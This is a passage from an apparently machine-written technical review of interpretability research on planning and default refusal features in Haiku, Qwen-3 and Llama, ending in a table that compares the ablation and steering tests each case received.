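Goodfire reports no ablation, clamping or swap, so the evidence doesn't support a verdict on the circuit's structure. The features' effects may add together, or the features may act as backups for each other or form a halo. Features 461858 and 349410 would make a good first pair to ablate separately and together, because both are active for 1711 and promote overlapping years. Goodfire suggests selecting features from many prompts instead of one, which might remove distracting features.

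### Planning a rhyme in Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues investigated whether a language model chooses the last word of a rhyming line only when it gets there. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line began. At that line break, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these fed "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected to find the rhyme and the meaning combining at the end of that line.

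To check whether position mattered, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" at one token at a time. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. The change therefore doesn't produce "green" wherever it is made, but the test doesn't show whether unrelated features of equal strength would also have had an effect at the line break.

They also tested whether the planned word shapes the rest of the line. In the graph for the earlier word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose a different connecting word that suited "habit". They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. With "green", for example, a line about a peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant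 green."

The injections are evidence that a planned word can be sufficient to determine the ending. The planned word "rabbit" looks necessary, and therefore core, for producing the word "rabbit", but it is probably redundant for producing any rhyme, because "habit" can take over. The evidence supports a chain from sound to planned word to output, with at least two possible planned words.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed those features, or the model may not have planned.

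### Planning across the Qwen-3 models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* applies a stricter definition of planning to five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model plans forward when its internal representation of a word causes it to produce that word later, and plans backward when the same representation causes it to write a context that leads up to the word. A feature for "Austin" that is active when the model reads "The capital of Texas" is evidence of backward planning only if it also helps cause the next word, "is".

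The simplest test uses the words "a" and "an". To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The test set contained 458 descriptions, 105 of which required "an". All the models usually succeeded when the right word was "a". The two smallest never chose "an", and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose it in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

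The graphs contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", which fed "say a/an" features. Zeroing the planning features where a model had succeeded reduced its success on "an", and multiplying them by five where it had failed increased its success greatly. The middle-sized models also improved, so they seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a", which the models tend to produce by default. On these prompts, features for the planned word can be active even though the choice of "a" doesn't depend on them. So a feature can be core on one prompt and unnecessary on another with the same structure.

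As a control, the study boosted random features at the same position. This didn't improve the results, although zeroing random features occasionally did some harm. The researchers then used a form of clamping, changing the planning features while freezing all the others. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planning features did harm as often as it helped. This supports the circuit of several steps that the graph suggests, in which the "accountant" feature promotes "an" mainly through intermediate features.

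Longer plans were much weaker. The researchers collected 985 opening lines for couplets and asked each model to write the second line. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, the researchers then multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 to suppress them, and added features for a different rhyme at seven times their normal activation. The larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. This is evidence of forward planning, though the intervention was strong and the researchers chose its strength by trial and error.

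The steered models also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. To test whether this was backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the changed lines and had the steered model complete them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line, so the changed words didn't prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original ones. The researchers found no strong evidence of backward planning.

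Their graphs suggest a simpler mechanism for most couplets. As the second line nears its end, the model attends back to the end of the first line and retrieves its sound. Some of the larger models' graphs also contained features for a specific word slightly before it appeared, such as a feature for "night" before "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets. Adding such features to ordinary stories sometimes made the models write a whole phrase leading up to the word.

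The contrast with Haiku may reflect a real difference between the models, although the experiments also differed. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's lines changed to suit the injected word, but they don't report the test with the last word removed. Without that test, we can't compare how well the two kinds of model plan backwards.

### When the decisive feature is inactive

Ordinary attribution graphs leave out inactive features, and one of Haiku's circuits depends on them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it has no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found that "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question. When the same question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features.

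Zeroing the "can't answer" features on the Jordan question would test very little, because they are already inactive or weak. The researchers therefore changed the "known answer" features, which suppress them. Activating these features on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

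The same mechanism may explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active on his name, and inhibiting them strongly enough led the model to decline to answer.

Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model refuse, and most interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The evidence supports a default response that other features suppress, but it doesn't establish that these are the only features that suppress it.

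### The tests that each case received

Anthropic's researchers typically changed whole supernodes at once, so their results don't show which members were core. Testing every neuron and every pair would take 276 runs per prompt for the 23 neurons in the Llama diagram and 33,153 for all 257 traced neurons. Even the larger number is feasible on a model of that size.

In the table below, a single ablation suppresses one unit or one group at a time, and a joint ablation suppresses several groups together.

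| Case | Single ablation | Joint ablation | Clamping | Swap | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, Haiku | Whole groups | Not reported | Not reported | "Texas" for "California" | Not reported |
| Dallas, Llama neurons | Groups and one neuron | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Verb agreement, Llama neurons | Not reported | The whole circuit, and everything outside it | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
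| Addition, Haiku | Whole groups | Not reported | Not reported | Lookup features, in a citation | Not reported |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Rhymes, Haiku | Whole groups | "Rabbit" and "habit", with "green" added | Not reported | One planned word for another | Other positions only |
| "A" or "an", Qwen-3 | All planning features as one group | Not reported | Other features frozen | Not reported | Random features at the same position |
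| Rhymes, Qwen-3 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | One rhyme for another | Not reported |
| Known people, Haiku | Whole groups | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
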